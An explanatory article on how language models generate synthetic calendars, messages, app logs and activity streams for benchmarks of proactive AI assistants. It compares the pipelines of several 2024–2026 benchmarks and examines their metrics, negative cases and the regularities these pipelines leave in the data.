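# Synthetic device-state traces written by language models for testing proactive assistants

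## What is a synthetic device-state trace, and why do benchmarks use one?

A device-state trace is a time-stamped record of what a phone or computer holds and what happens on it, such as calendar entries, messages, locations, app sessions and the user's actions. A trace is synthetic when a language model has written all or part of it and no real person's device produced it. Researchers use these traces to train and test proactive assistants, which are AI systems that watch the record and offer help without being asked. Researchers can test an ordinary assistant by giving it an instruction and checking the result, but a proactive assistant gets no instruction, so they use a trace to supply the circumstances it should respond to.

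The idea of a proactive assistant is older than language models. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) draws on Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on weighing the benefit of automated help against the disruption of interrupting someone. It defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request.

At every moment the assistant has to decide whether to speak and, if so, what to offer. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls these decisions "When to Assist" and "How to Assist" and runs them in that order, so the model composes an offer only after judging that the user needs one. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) further divides offers into drawing the user's attention to something, preparing work for later use, and carrying out an action with effects in the world, such as sending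 a message or paying a bill.

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the assistant's prediction as P_t = f(E_t, A_t, S_t). E_t stands for events in the environment at time t (an email arrives), A_t for the user's activities (typing, clicking), S_t for the state of the device (open pages, stored files), and P_t for the task that the assistant predicts. P_t can also be empty, which counts as correct when the user needs no help and incorrect when the user does.

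### A worked example

The following trace is invented for illustration and does not come from any dataset. It is based on a persona, a short written description of the imaginary user. Here the user is a 39-year-old surveyor with a seven-year-old daughter.

| Line | Time | Place | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:30 | Home | Calendar shows "Dr Adeyemi, follow-up, 09:00–09:45, Northgate Clinic" |
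| 2 | 08:20 | Hill Road School | Phone stays four minutes, then moves on |
| 3 | 08:26 | On the road | User sends a message: "dropped her off, going straight to the clinic" |
| 4 | 08:51 | Northgate Clinic | Phone arrives |
| 5 | 08:56 | Northgate Clinic | User switches on Do Not Disturb |
| 6 | 09:12 | Northgate Clinic | Incoming call from an unknown number, silenced |
| 7 | 09:14 | Northgate Clinic | Incoming call from "Hill Road School office", silenced |
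| 8 | 09:15 | Northgate Clinic | Phone locked, no user action since 08:56 |

Lines 3 and 5 make up the activity stream, the part of a trace that lists the user's actions in order. Line 7 is the trigger cue, the detail that makes an offer of help appropriate. It depends on lines 2 and 3, from which an assistant can infer that the user has a child at the school. The assistant should light up the screen with a notice that the school office has rung, and offer to send a message saying that the user will ring back at 09:45. Nothing in the trace permits it to answer the call or switch off Do Not Disturb.

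Replacing the caller in line 7 with the unknown number from line 6, and leaving the other seven lines alone, turns the trace into a negative case, a test item in which the assistant should offer nothing. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) describes Do Not Disturb as a system feature for suppressing non-essential notifications, and the user switched it on to avoid interruptions like two calls from a stranger. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes whole negative sequences, made up of aimless browsing with no goal that an assistant could act on.

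A researcher can also get negative cases by stopping the trace early. After line 6, for example, the assistant still has no reason to speak. Pei and colleagues replay each scenario only up to a chosen event and ask the model for a response at that point. They include points where help would come too early or too late. Their 400 scenarios, with four to six events each, give 2,160 such checkpoints.

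Without negative cases, a test would reward the assistant that talks most. One of the ten models in the same study, Qwen3.8-27B, stayed quiet in only 0.38% of its responses. It never stayed quiet when the user needed help, but the human judges accepted only 55.13% of its responses. Across all ten models, 61.20% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

Each test item needs a ground-truth label, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. In the clinic example, the label is "stay silent" through line 6 and "offer to send a message" from line 7 onwards.

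### Why researchers invent traces

The most obvious reason to use synthetic traces is privacy. A trace of a real morning shows where someone lives, which doctor they see and where their child goes to school. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), a study of what an observer can infer from an assistant's actions, lists privacy regulation, consent requirements and data-governance rules as obstacles to collecting, sharing and reusing real data with private labels attached. When Tang and colleagues recorded real computer use, software filtered out sensitive applications, including banking and medical ones, during recording. A model then searched the screenshots for personal details, and the volunteers reviewed what remained and could delete any of it. The researchers acknowledge that this filtering may tilt the dataset towards less sensitive kinds of work. Such a tilt would leave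 fewer episodes like a morning at a clinic.

Real traces also take a long time to collect. Tang and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of recording to obtain 28,528 events, mostly from students. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model that runs on the user's own device, explains that the model was trained on invented "digital lives" because real-world data is hard to collect at scale. Each life has 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of correspondence. Writing the scenarios by hand would avoid the privacy problem but would still take a lot of work. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, found that they could not write as many scenarios as they wanted by hand, so they had a language model draft them and then checked each one themselves.

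An invented trace also comes with its labels. Li, Pan and Wang (2026), in *PROEVENT*, test whether an assistant can keep a user's timetable up to date by reading chat messages. They first generate the true history of each appointment, including every change of time, place or participants. A language model then writes the conversations in which people negotiate those changes. Comparing the true schedule before and after each step gives the correct timetable entry.

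Recordings of real activity don't come labelled with what the user needed. Chai and colleagues had three people look at each sequence of screenshots with a user profile and write down what the user probably wanted. They kept only the goals that at least two of the three had named, and they concede that human goals are subjective. Tang and colleagues instead treated the moments when a user turned to an AI tool as the moments when help was due. Those moments can be observed directly, but they leave out every need that the user met in some other way or never noticed, and meeting unnoticed needs is a large part of a proactive assistant's purpose.

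The last reason is that synthetic traces can cover rare situations. A school rarely calls a parent during a medical appointment, so a researcher might wait years to record such a call on a volunteer's phone. An author can write the scenario in a minute, and can write equal numbers of every kind of situation. Pei and colleagues had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, invent 50 people across ten areas of life and, for each person, two scenarios of each of four types: a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk and an optional benefit. They warn that this even spread is not an estimate of how often such needs arise in everyday life.

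### What the author decides

Whoever writes the trace also decides what counts as a clue, and this drawback comes with all four advantages. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives its personas a "habits" field of rules that pair a trigger with an action, such as disabling the weekend alarm on Friday night. A language model writes weeks of log entries from each persona, and people review them for consistency and plausibility. The same habits then determine when the assistant should step in.

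Each log entry has a time, a location, an action, a category and a label that separates relevant entries from noise. The assistant receives only the time, location and action. The noisier version of the logs adds roughly 25% more entries as distractions, such as advertisements, scam messages and accidental taps. Entries on a real phone aren't labeled as relevant or noise. An advertisement may remind someone to buy a present, and a routine that someone has followed for three weeks may be irrelevant in the fourth.

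In the clinic example, another author could reasonably decide that a patient in a consultation wants no interruption before 09:45, and label the same trace as a negative case. Such disagreement is common even over scenarios that have passed automatic checks. Pei and colleagues gave each of their 400 scenarios to two human reviewers, and only 214 received approval from both. A third reviewer settled the cases with one approval, and 111 scenarios went back for revision. The reviewers were judging the timing, the evidence and the limits of the assistant's authority, all of which a trace's author has to decide in advance.

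### Synthetic, mixed and recorded datasets

Datasets differ in how much of the trace a model wrote. In a fully synthetic dataset, the people, their records and the events are all fictional. A fully recorded dataset takes its traces from real users, although software may select and annotate them. Mixed datasets contain both synthetic and recorded material.

Tang and colleagues compare six datasets for proactive assistants. They mark their own dataset and FingerTip 20K, a collection of long-term Android use, as real-world data. They mark the other four "Mixed", meaning that these combine real signals with simulated components. None of the six is fully synthetic. Li and colleagues, however, say that most existing work relies on synthetic datasets because real data is hard to acquire.

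The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because much of a "mixed" dataset can be generated. Lu and colleagues recorded real computer activity, but mainly to give a language model examples to imitate. The 6,790 events in their training set are generated, while they describe the 233 test events as collected in the real world. Tang and colleagues mark this dataset as mixed in their comparison, but mistakenly call the 6,790 events real in their review of earlier work. It is useful to check whether the trace, the label or only the examples came from people.

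| Work | Kind | What came from people | What a model wrote | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fully synthetic | Curation of personas, review of logs | Personas and logs | Habits in the persona |
| Li and colleagues | Fully synthetic | Checks on items that failed automatic tests | Chats | A schedule fixed before the chats |
| Pei and colleagues | Fully synthetic | Audit of scenarios | Users, app contents and events | Experts' verdicts on each response |
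| Lu and colleagues | Mixed | Recorded activity, votes on offers of help | Scenarios and training events | A model trained to imitate the votes |
| Tang and colleagues | Recorded | Screens and app use | Annotations only | Moments when the user turned to an AI tool |

### Precision, recall and F1

Most of these benchmarks use classification metrics to score the assistant's decisions about when to speak. Precision is the share of the assistant's offers that the user needed. Recall is the share of the user's needs that the assistant met with an offer. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low when either one is low. Tang and colleagues associate low precision with users learning to ignore the alerts, and low recall with users having to find help on their own.

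A poor assistant can still get a respectable F1. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached a precision of 52.7%, a recall of 96.2%, an F1 of 68.1% and an accuracy of 54.9% on the recorded data of Tang and colleagues, which implies that about half of the test moments called for help. An assistant that spoke at every moment of such a test would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%.

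Precision also depends on how many negative cases the author includes. Suppose an assistant offers help in 90% of the moments when the user needs it and in 20% of the moments when the user does not. If half of 1,000 test moments call for help, the assistant makes 450 useful offers and 100 useless ones, a precision of 82%. If only 50 of the 1,000 do, it makes 45 useful offers and 190 useless ones, and precision falls to 19%, though the assistant has not changed. Daily life is surely closer to the second mix. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for timing by reporting two rates that do not depend on the mix: how often the assistant acts when no action is due, and how often it does nothing when one is.

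Measures with the same name may also be defined differently. Lu and colleagues count both accepted offers and correct silences towards recall, so the 98.11% they report for GPT-4o is not comparable with a recall figure from Tang and colleagues.

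## How do language models invent a person's calendar, messages and app records?

Researchers usually build a synthetic trace in stages. Each stage has its own prompt, and the text that the model writes at one stage becomes part of the prompt for the next. Pipelines differ in detail, but most include these steps:

1. Choose a starting point, such as a persona, a topic of conversation or a kind of help that an assistant might offer.
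2. Write the user's facts and habits, such as a job, an address, an allergy or a Friday routine.
3. Expand those facts into dated records, such as calendar entries, messages, orders and notifications.
4. Plant the trigger cue among the records.
5. Write the expected response, which may be an offer, an action or silence.
6. Filter the results with automatic checks and, in most cases, human reviewers.

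Some benchmarks, such as the environment that Nathani and colleagues built, go on to have a model act as the user inside working apps.

A writer could produce the clinic example by life-first generation, which starts with a person and then looks for occasions to help. The writer would invent the surveyor, add a daughter and a doctor, write the calendar entry and the message, and then look for a moment when an assistant could be useful. The writer could instead use evidence-first generation, which starts with the occasion and builds a person around it. Starting from the idea of a school that rings a parent who cannot answer, the writer would invent the child, then a reason for the parent's silence, and then the clinic, the calendar entry and the job.

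A reader could not tell which method produced the eight finished lines. Over thousands of traces, though, the two methods are likely to produce different patterns, because in evidence-first generation the model writes most of the record to support one offer of help.

### KnowU-Bench: a profile expanded into a log

Chen and colleagues begin KnowU-Bench with four invented people: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. A language model helped write each profile from a broad character type, and the team then edited it into YAML, a plain-text format for nested fields. Every profile has the same seven top-level fields. The examples below come from the researcher's profile.

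| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, age, occupation, employer | Aiden Lin, 34, associate professor at Peking University |
| Locations | Home, workplace, delivery instructions | A flat in Haidian District; Science Building 1 |
| Digital context | Devices, language, time zone, display settings | MacBook Pro, Android phone, dark mode |
| Habits | Rules that pair a trigger with an action | Checks new papers every morning |
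| Preferences | Food, shopping, travel, apps, style of communication | No peanuts; pays with Alipay |
| Decision criteria | Priorities for resolving conflicts | Time matters more than money |
| Social graph | Contacts, their urgency and preferred channels | The dean: notify at once through every channel |

Chen and colleagues do not name the model that writes the logs from these profiles. The morning habit of Aiden Lin, the researcher, appears in the log as entries about browsing papers at 08:31 at home on 1 January, at 08:35 on the subway the next day, at 08:25 at home the day after, and at 08:33 at the university on 8 January. The entries aren't labelled as a habit, so the assistant has to notice the repetition. The profile goes only to the user simulator, a second language model that plays the user and answers the assistant's questions.

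In KnowU-Bench, the habits determine when the assistant should act and the preferences determine what it should choose, so the correct answer is set before the model writes any log entries. KnowU-Bench writes the person's life first, but it builds the occasions for help into that life from the start.

The benchmark has 64 proactive tasks, and each situation appears once for each of the four people, which implies 16 situations. This reuse is a helpful control because an assistant cannot succeed just by learning that people need help in the morning. At 08:10 the grandmother normally checks the Beijing weather at home, so the assistant should start that routine for her, but it should do nothing at that hour for someone without the habit. With only four people, however, an oddity in one profile can affect a quarter of the proactive tasks.

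Models that received the whole log did no worse when Chen and colleagues added noise to it. MAI-UI-8B succeeded in 11.1% of personalised and proactive tasks with clean logs and 13.6% with noisy ones. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 13.6% to 17.2%, and UI-Venus-1.5-8B from 15.6% to 20.3%. Differences of this size may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the extra entries made the useful ones harder to find.

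### ProVoice-Bench: a topic turned into a conversation

ProVoice-Bench tests voice assistants that can hear a conversation and read the apps on the user's phone. In *From Reactive to Proactive*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) start from topics rather than people. They draw a theme at random from a collection of dialogue topics, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max writes the contents of the user's apps around it. These contents include details for later use, such as a meeting time, a dietary restriction or a medical condition.

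At the next stage a model receives the app contents, a list of available tools and one of four task types:

- acting on an intention that the user has not stated outright;
- speaking up when a topic that the user named in advance comes up;
- reacting to a sound that the user named in advance, such as an alarm;
- correcting a spoken statement that contradicts the records on the phone.

The model uses this material to write a scene that specifies the cue, the setting and the timing of events. The scene becomes a script, and a speech generator converts it to audio in voices that match the characters' genders. Xu and colleagues then join the lines with pauses and add background noise. The pause lengths are drawn from a bell curve, averaging 0.75 seconds for ordinary conversation. The benchmark has 1,182 samples, including positive and negative cases.

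Suppose Qwen3-Max has written a calendar with a dentist's appointment at three on Thursday. In a scene for the correction task, the user might tell a friend that Thursday afternoon is free, and the assistant should interrupt. If the user says it is taken, the assistant should stay silent.

The model settles the answer only when it writes the scene, after the app records exist. This makes ProVoice-Bench life-first, although Qwen3-Max has already supplied the hints that the scene will use. Those hints affect how well models do on the test. In the dentist conversation, for example, nothing sounds wrong without the calendar. When Xu and colleagues withheld the app records, models caught far fewer contradictions and became worse at inferring unstated intentions.

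Xu and colleagues call the samples carefully selected, but they describe no human review of them and give no rejection rate.

### MemoProBench: a year of memories around one reminder

*MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs first-person video clips with a year of invented memories. The assistant watches the clip, can search the memories, and must give one reminder at the right moment. The paper's benchmark, MemoProBench, contains 1,804 such pairs, with 904 for training, 100 for development and 800 for evaluation. The memories are captions of what the user saw and said rather than phone records, but inventing a consistent life is much the same task.

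An average history contains 946 events over 362 days, or two to three a day. About 28,100 captions describe them, roughly 30 per event. The history totals about 618,000 tokens (word fragments). It combines milestones from a main storyline, interests that follow from the persona, ordinary happenings that serve as distractors, and the evidence for the reminder. The evidence takes up about 1,200 tokens, or 0.19% of the total.

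In one sample, a general memory records that the user is sensitive to caffeine and avoids concentrated tablets. A dated memory, seven days old, records that the user tried caffeine pills, felt wired for hours and slept badly. The expected reminder is to skip the tablets and choose tea or a small coffee.

The clips in MemoProBench come from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video of real activities. Because the footage existed before the life was invented, the memory that justifies a reminder had to fit something already visible in the clip. In this respect MemoProBench is evidence-first, and the rest of the year surrounds a small set of relevant captions. Human annotators verified the trigger window, the interval in the clip when the reminder would be timely.

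Evidence is easy to remove when it is kept separate from the rest of the history. Zeng and colleagues created 150 negative cases by deleting the evidence and leaving the clip unchanged. An assistant based on Qwen3.8-27B, which retrieved related memories at every step, still spoke in 77.3% of these cases.

The separation also allows an experiment that would be difficult with a real person's memories, because the researchers know exactly which captions matter. When GPT-5.3-Chat received the evidence only during the trigger window, it produced a single correct and timely reminder in 96% of 150 clips. The figure fell to 38% when the evidence was visible throughout the clip and the model had to choose the moment itself. Without any history, none of the four models in the comparison exceeded 0.6%, so the clips alone do not reveal the reminders.

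### ProactiveMobile: a command turned into a situation

*ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes each situation in four parts. The user profile contains personal details, habits and preferences. Device status includes the battery, location and notifications, and world information covers the weather, the time of day and public holidays. The behavioural trajectory lists the user's recent actions. The dataset has 3,660 test items and 8,876 training items. In half of these items, the trajectory is a series of real screenshots from existing datasets or the researchers' own recordings, and in the other half a model wrote it as text.

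For the written half, the pipeline starts with a command, such as a request for driving directions to a mountain. A model invents a situation in which that command would be the obvious next step but the user has not yet given it. The user might be about to leave or already planning the route. The model then lists the phone data that would reveal the situation and organises them into a trigger, some background conditions and a short profile. It expands this outline into three different full records. This is a strong form of evidence-first generation, because the pipeline chooses the help before the model creates either the evidence or the person.

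The pipeline chooses at random among Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to write profiles, device states and world information. Another model, o1, checks whether the result is plausible, and the pipeline discards and regenerates any draft that fails. The screenshots also limit what the models can invent. For example, if an image shows a charging symbol but no percentage, the instructions for repairing faulty records forbid the model to make up a battery level.

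One record describes a 25-year-old photography enthusiast in Sydney:

| Part of the record | Relevant content | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | Often searches for a Sony camera, buys from American shops, prefers payment services with low fees, has used the money-transfer app Wise | Looked up the capital of China |
| Device status | 09:45 on a Tuesday; Amazon and Wise installed; Amazon notification about items in the shopping cart | |
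| World information | Current exchange rate; news that new payment firms are often cheaper than banks | News of a planned Mars mission |
| Behavioural trajectory | User is checking the exchange rate between US and Australian dollars | |

The expected response is an offer to open Wise, check the rate and complete the payment. Neither GPT-5 nor o1 made a recommendation, which the benchmark counts as an error. But a user who already has Wise installed and is looking at exchange rates might not have needed the suggestion.

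The correct answer can differ from the original command. Six models read the record and together propose 30 possible next steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups similar proposals, and the pipeline keeps up to three with the most support. Claude Sonnet 4 then translates each into calls to a fixed set of 63 phone functions, or into an empty list if the assistant should do nothing.

Kong and colleagues also test three of the six models that propose answers (o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro). This overlap is a legitimate concern, but the scores show no consistent advantage for the three. Their success rates were 15.71%, 6.80% and 8.91% respectively, compared with 7.39% for GPT-5, which wrote background information but proposed no answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the most roles, because it also writes the noise, reviews the records and judges whether a tested model's answer matches the key. Kong and colleagues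 report 98% agreement between its judgements and those of human experts.

The pipeline adds the noise after the six models have proposed their answers. The noise is 5 to 20 times as long as the relevant text, so the tested models read a much longer record than those six did. If the noise contains a second good reason to offer help, the answer key will omit it unless a reviewer notices. Kong and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the model to add only material that leaves the original recommendation unchanged.

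A program first removes records with format errors, then Gemini 2.5 Pro looks for implausible or inconsistent ones, and finally 30 trained annotators examine the rest. Three annotators label each item independently, and it is kept only if at least two agree. This review took four months and cost $210,000, or about $17 per item if it covered the training set as well and $57 if it covered only the test set. Checking synthetic records this carefully can use up much of the money saved by generating them.

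### How the order of writing shapes the records

| Work | Starting point | Where the answer becomes fixed | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A person | In the profile, before the log | Human review of logs |
| Xu and colleagues | A topic | In the scene, after the app records | No human review described |
| Zeng and colleagues | A video clip | In the evidence for one reminder | Human verification of trigger windows |
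| Kong and colleagues | A command or screenshots | In a vote among six models, before the noise | Program, model and 30 annotators |

None of the four papers measures the patterns these choices leave in the records, but the construction steps and published examples suggest what to expect.

Evidence-first generation probably produces records in which too many details support the same conclusion. In the Sydney record, even the financial news points towards Wise. This is partly deliberate, because Kong and colleagues tell the model to work the background conditions into the device status, the world information and the trajectory.

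Kong and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing one part of the input at a time. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the dataset, succeeded on 20.82% of items with the full record and slightly more when any part was removed: 21.18% without the user profile, 20.98% without the device status, 21.31% without the world information and 22.19% without the trajectory. They explain that signals in real environments often overlap. They do, but a real user's last few actions also often contain information that appears nowhere else, so removing them should do some harm. Difficulty with reading screenshots cannot fully explain the result either, because success on the written items rose from 26.04% to 29.32% without the trajectory. It is more likely that the generator had repeated the important clues elsewhere, though this is untested.

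*Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 20.82% as its baseline, although Kong and colleagues report 19.15% in their main results. Ding and colleagues trained a small network on the same dataset to decide when to speak, and a larger model to compose the offer. Success rose to 41.15%, and unnecessary offers fell from 13.76% to 7.21% of the cases where the assistant should have stayed silent. These gains could come from a better understanding of users' needs, familiarity with how the generator writes, or both.

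The position of the trigger is probably another regularity. When the trigger is something the user does on the phone, Kong and colleagues require it to be the last step of the trajectory and allow noise only before it. The rule makes sense because the assistant should respond when the trigger occurs, not ten actions later, but it also lets an assistant find the trigger by its position. MemoProBench simplifies in a similar way by giving each clip exactly one trigger window, whereas a real hour may contain several reasons to speak or none.

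Noise may also be recognisable if a model writes it in a separate pass and is told to keep it irrelevant. On a real phone, irrelevant records are connected with the rest of the person's life, but the items about the capital of China and the Mars mission have no connection with anything else in the Sydney record. An assistant could ignore both for that reason, without considering whether the user might care about them.

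Negative cases, where the assistant should stay silent, need particular care when the generator knows the right answer. Kong and colleagues instruct the automatic reviewer to reject such cases if, for example, the user has no fixed hobbies and is aimless and indecisive, or the weather keeps alternating between good and bad. Presumably the generator had been writing people with nothing going on because nothing was supposed to happen. If the reviewer let records like these through, an assistant could identify a negative case from the profile alone.

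Deleting the evidence, as in MemoProBench, avoids that problem because the rest of the person's life stays the same. But if the evidence contained the only mention of an object in the history, an assistant could do well by speaking whenever it found the object in memory. MemoProBench appears to have some protection against this. Zeng and colleagues' assistant uses a filter to discard memories that are accurate but do not justify a reminder, and its score fell from 37.3% to 24.0% without the filter. The histories must therefore contain memories that can prompt unneeded reminders, alongside the evidence.

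Life-first generation can produce distractors that belong to the same person as the useful records, but the log may follow the profile too faithfully. In the sample entries from KnowU-Bench, Aiden Lin confirms on 5 January that his lunch contains no peanut oil, orders Kung Pao chicken without peanuts on 7 January, and checks on 26 January that his Japanese rice bowl has no peanut sauce. A real person who avoids peanuts would mostly order food that raises no such question, and the delivery app would list only the dishes, whereas the invented entries also include the reason for the choice. On the four sample mornings when he reads papers, he also starts at nearly the same time, within a ten-minute range. Chen and colleagues picked these entries as illustrations, so the complete logs may be less tidy.

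Starting from a topic, as in ProVoice-Bench, probably makes the app contents more coherent than those on a real phone. A real calendar may contain a dentist's appointment, a colleague's leaving party and a reminder about the bins, while the messages on the same phone concern something else. If Qwen3-Max wrote most of the app contents around one subject, an assistant would have fewer unrelated records to search through.

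A model that looks for occasions to help can find only the ones it recognises, so any need that the model writing the scenes for ProVoice-Bench misses never becomes a test item. The vote in ProactiveMobile may have a similar effect, because it favours suggestions that several models make and drops unusual ones, including any that a real user would have liked best.

Human reviewers can catch errors within a record more easily than patterns across many records, because each record can be plausible on its own. One man who asks about peanuts is not strange, and neither is one trajectory that ends with the trigger. A reviewer would have to compare a few hundred records to notice that nearly all of them follow the same pattern. A rejection rate would at least show how often the generator makes errors within a record, but Chen, Xu, Kong and their colleagues do not report one.

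## How do language models produce streams of user actions?

A language model can write a calendar or a message thread as a finished document. An activity stream is harder to write because each action depends on earlier ones. A user cannot save a file that does not exist, and what a user does next depends on whether they accepted or refused an offer of help. Researchers therefore tend to generate the stream one step at a time. One model plays the user, and a simulated device keeps track of what each action changes. The device can be another language model that describes the consequences, or ordinary software that enforces them.

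### ProactiveBench: events written as sentences

Lu and colleagues used a language model to simulate the device when they built ProactiveBench, their dataset for proactive agents. They recorded real activity for the model to imitate, using a monitoring program based on ActivityWatch, an open-source activity tracker. The program captured keyboard and mouse input, clipboard contents, web pages and the use of development tools. They merged the raw log into coherent segments, and a language model rewrote these as plain sentences, such as "The user opens a new browser tab and navigates to the Google homepage."

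The pipeline then generated the training events as follows:

1. Human annotators supply some starting jobs, and GPT-4o invents more of them in coding, writing and daily life.
2. The pipeline lists the entities that each job involves, such as a browser, an editor and any tools the assistant could use. It adds details such as their status and the date.
3. It writes example events for this scenario, using the recorded events as a guide.
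4. GPT-4o, acting as the user, describes what it is doing to complete the job.
5. The "environment gym", a simulated setting in which an AI system can act, turns that description into events one by one. Its prompt includes a random selection of the example events.
6. After each event, GPT-4o updates the state of the entities and the simulated clock moves forward.
7. The assistant reads the new event and either proposes a task or stays silent.
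8. If the simulated user accepts the proposal, the assistant carries out the task with the available tools, and each of its actions produces another event. If the user refuses, the gym carries on without the assistant.

Suppose the job is to write a blog post about a bakery, and the simulated user says it is looking for a photograph. The gym might produce three events, in which the user opens a browser tab, searches for "sourdough loaf" and downloads an image. GPT-4o would then record that the browser has one more tab open and the downloads folder contains one more file. At this point the assistant could offer to resize the image for the post.

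The 6,790 training events come from 136 scenarios, or about 50 per scenario. The three areas are almost equal in size, with 2,275 events in coding, 2,354 in writing and 2,161 in daily life.

The gym's instructions call for occasional failures and unexpected events, and the simulated user is told not to be "overly predictable". But the gym must also connect each event logically to the previous one. Real people often break off in the middle of a task to read the news or answer a message, and return twenty minutes later having forgotten what they were doing. A model that has to connect events logically will probably write fewer such episodes.

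### Real activity in a model's words

Lu and colleagues describe the 233 test events, which come from 12 scenarios, as real. The paper's introduction is less clear about their origin, because it mentions the test set right after explaining that the gym generates events to reflect the recorded activity. Most likely, people performed the actions and a language model wrote the sentences describing them.

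The published samples support this reading. One test sample has timestamps within half an hour of those in the published raw log. The researchers used another sequence from the same afternoon for a different part of the project. It begins with the user typing "badrandResearch.m" and continues with work on a file called "brandResearch.md". This looks like a person's typo whose corrections weren't recorded, which a model would be less likely to invent.

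The benchmark's training events are generated, but its test events probably come from things people did. The assistant being tested sees only a model's description of those actions. Later papers can give the impression that the whole benchmark is a simulation. Nathani and colleagues, for example, refer to its events as generated.

### What "keystroke-like" data contains

Papers about proactive assistants often mention keyboard and mouse input, which may suggest a record of every key. The raw log that Lu and colleagues publish is less detailed than that. This excerpt covers about 14 seconds, with the times converted to clock time (UTC):

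| Start | Duration | Recorded input |
|---|---|---|
| 13:44:50.127 | 2.056 seconds | None |
| 13:44:53.215 | 10.267 seconds | Left mouse click; typed text "swift ui ctrl_l liebiao"; Enter |
| 13:45:04.513 | 0 seconds | None |

The person was evidently searching for how to make a list in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app screens. "Liebiao" is Chinese for "list", spelled in Latin letters, and "ctrl_l" is the left Control key. The log has a single start time and duration for the click, the text and the Enter key together. Researchers who study typing would want to know when each key was pressed and released, so they could calculate how long the person held it and how long they waited before the next one. The log doesn't distinguish ten seconds of steady typing from an eight-second pause followed by a quick burst.

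The rewriting removes more detail and adds interpretation. In one event in the published test sample, the user typed "insights related to digital payment systems improving public transportation", so the assistant receives a summary of the text instead of the text itself. In another, the user switched to a code editor "but does not perform any specific actions". The log would show only a period without input, during which the user might have been reading the code closely or might have been away from the computer.

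The timestamps also become less reliable. In the test sample, the last event has a timestamp more than five minutes earlier than the event listed before it. Another sequence has two events with the same timestamp, one about typing notes and one about working on the file that presumably contains them. The merging or the rewriting may have split one recorded moment into two events.

The language model makes up both the action and its timestamp. A "keystroke-like" event is therefore usually a sentence about typing with a timestamp attached. This may be enough for an assistant that needs to know which file the user is editing or what the user is searching for, but not for one that should notice hesitation, because the stream doesn't record a pause before a difficult word or a phrase deleted three times.

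### A reward model as the judge

A benchmark also needs a way to judge whether each offer of help is welcome. Lu and colleagues trained a reward model to imitate human verdicts so that they would not have to ask people about every response.

Nine language models each proposed a task for each event. The five proposals whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) were closest to one another went to three annotators. This selection probably removed the most unusual ideas. Each annotator accepted or rejected each proposal, or rejected all five if they thought the user needed no help. The majority verdict became the label. The annotators were computer science students, and they agreed with each other in 91.67% of cases on the test portion.

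This produced 1,760 labelled entries. The researchers used 1,640 to train LLaMA-3.1-8B and the remaining 120 to test it. The test covers four situations. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators' majority verdict.

| Situation | Did the user need help? | What did the assistant do? | Reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed need | Yes | Stayed silent | 80.00% | 3.33% |
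| Correct silence | No | Stayed silent | 86.67% | 100.00% |
| Accepted offer | Yes | Offered suitable help | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Unneeded offer | No | Offered help | 100.00% | 0.00% |

The reward model reached an F1 of 91.80%, compared with 67.04% for GPT-4o without special training. GPT-4o classified almost everything the assistant did as correct, including every unneeded offer of help and nearly every failure to offer needed help. A benchmark that used GPT-4o as the judge would therefore give a high score to an assistant that interrupted constantly.

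The reward model's score is impressive, but the test is small and leaves out an important situation. Judging by the percentages, the test had 30 entries of each type, and the model made ten errors, all in cases where the assistant stayed silent. None of the four situations, as the paper defines them, covers a user who needs help and an assistant that offers the wrong kind. This will often happen on a real computer, for example when the assistant offers to explain an error message to someone who wants to undo the last change.

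The way Lu and colleagues split the data may also have made the test easier. They assigned entries to the training and test sets at random, but annotators worked through each sequence event by event, so neighbouring entries share most of their history. If entries from the same sequence ended up in both sets, the reward model was trained on much of the material used to test it.

This reward model judges every assistant on the 233 test events. In another experiment, it also commented on each assistant's draft proposal before the final answer. With this feedback, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 64.60% to 56.00% and its recall from 98.11% to 56.76%. Lu and colleagues observed that models tended to make no proposal after receiving feedback. Allowing up to three proposals at once raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 52.15% to 78.80%, partly because the reward model needed to accept only one of them.

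### PARE: apps with rules

When a language model simulates a device, it can describe an action that no real device would allow. The ProactiveBench gym instructs the model to raise an error if an operation is impossible, but this works only if the model detects the problem. Nathani and colleagues replaced the simulated device with working software in the Proactive Agent Research Environment (PARE).

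Each app in PARE is a finite state machine, with a fixed set of screens as its states and fixed rules for moving between them. The email app has three states: the mailbox, an open email and a message the user is writing. From the mailbox, the simulated user can search, change folders, open an email or start a new one. The user can reply only after opening an email. PARE has nine such apps, for email, messages, contacts, the calendar, reminders, notes, shopping, taxis and flat-hunting. A home screen connects them, and the user can switch directly only to an app that is already open.

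At each turn, a language model acting as the user receives the name of the current app, its current screen and the actions available there. The model chooses one action, and the software carries it out and updates the user's screen and any affected data. The activity stream is the record of these choices.

The assistant has no such restrictions and can read data from any app directly. It also receives the full text of incoming messages, while the user sees a shortened notification until they open the message. While observing, the assistant can only read, wait or make a proposal. It can change something only after the user accepts the proposal.

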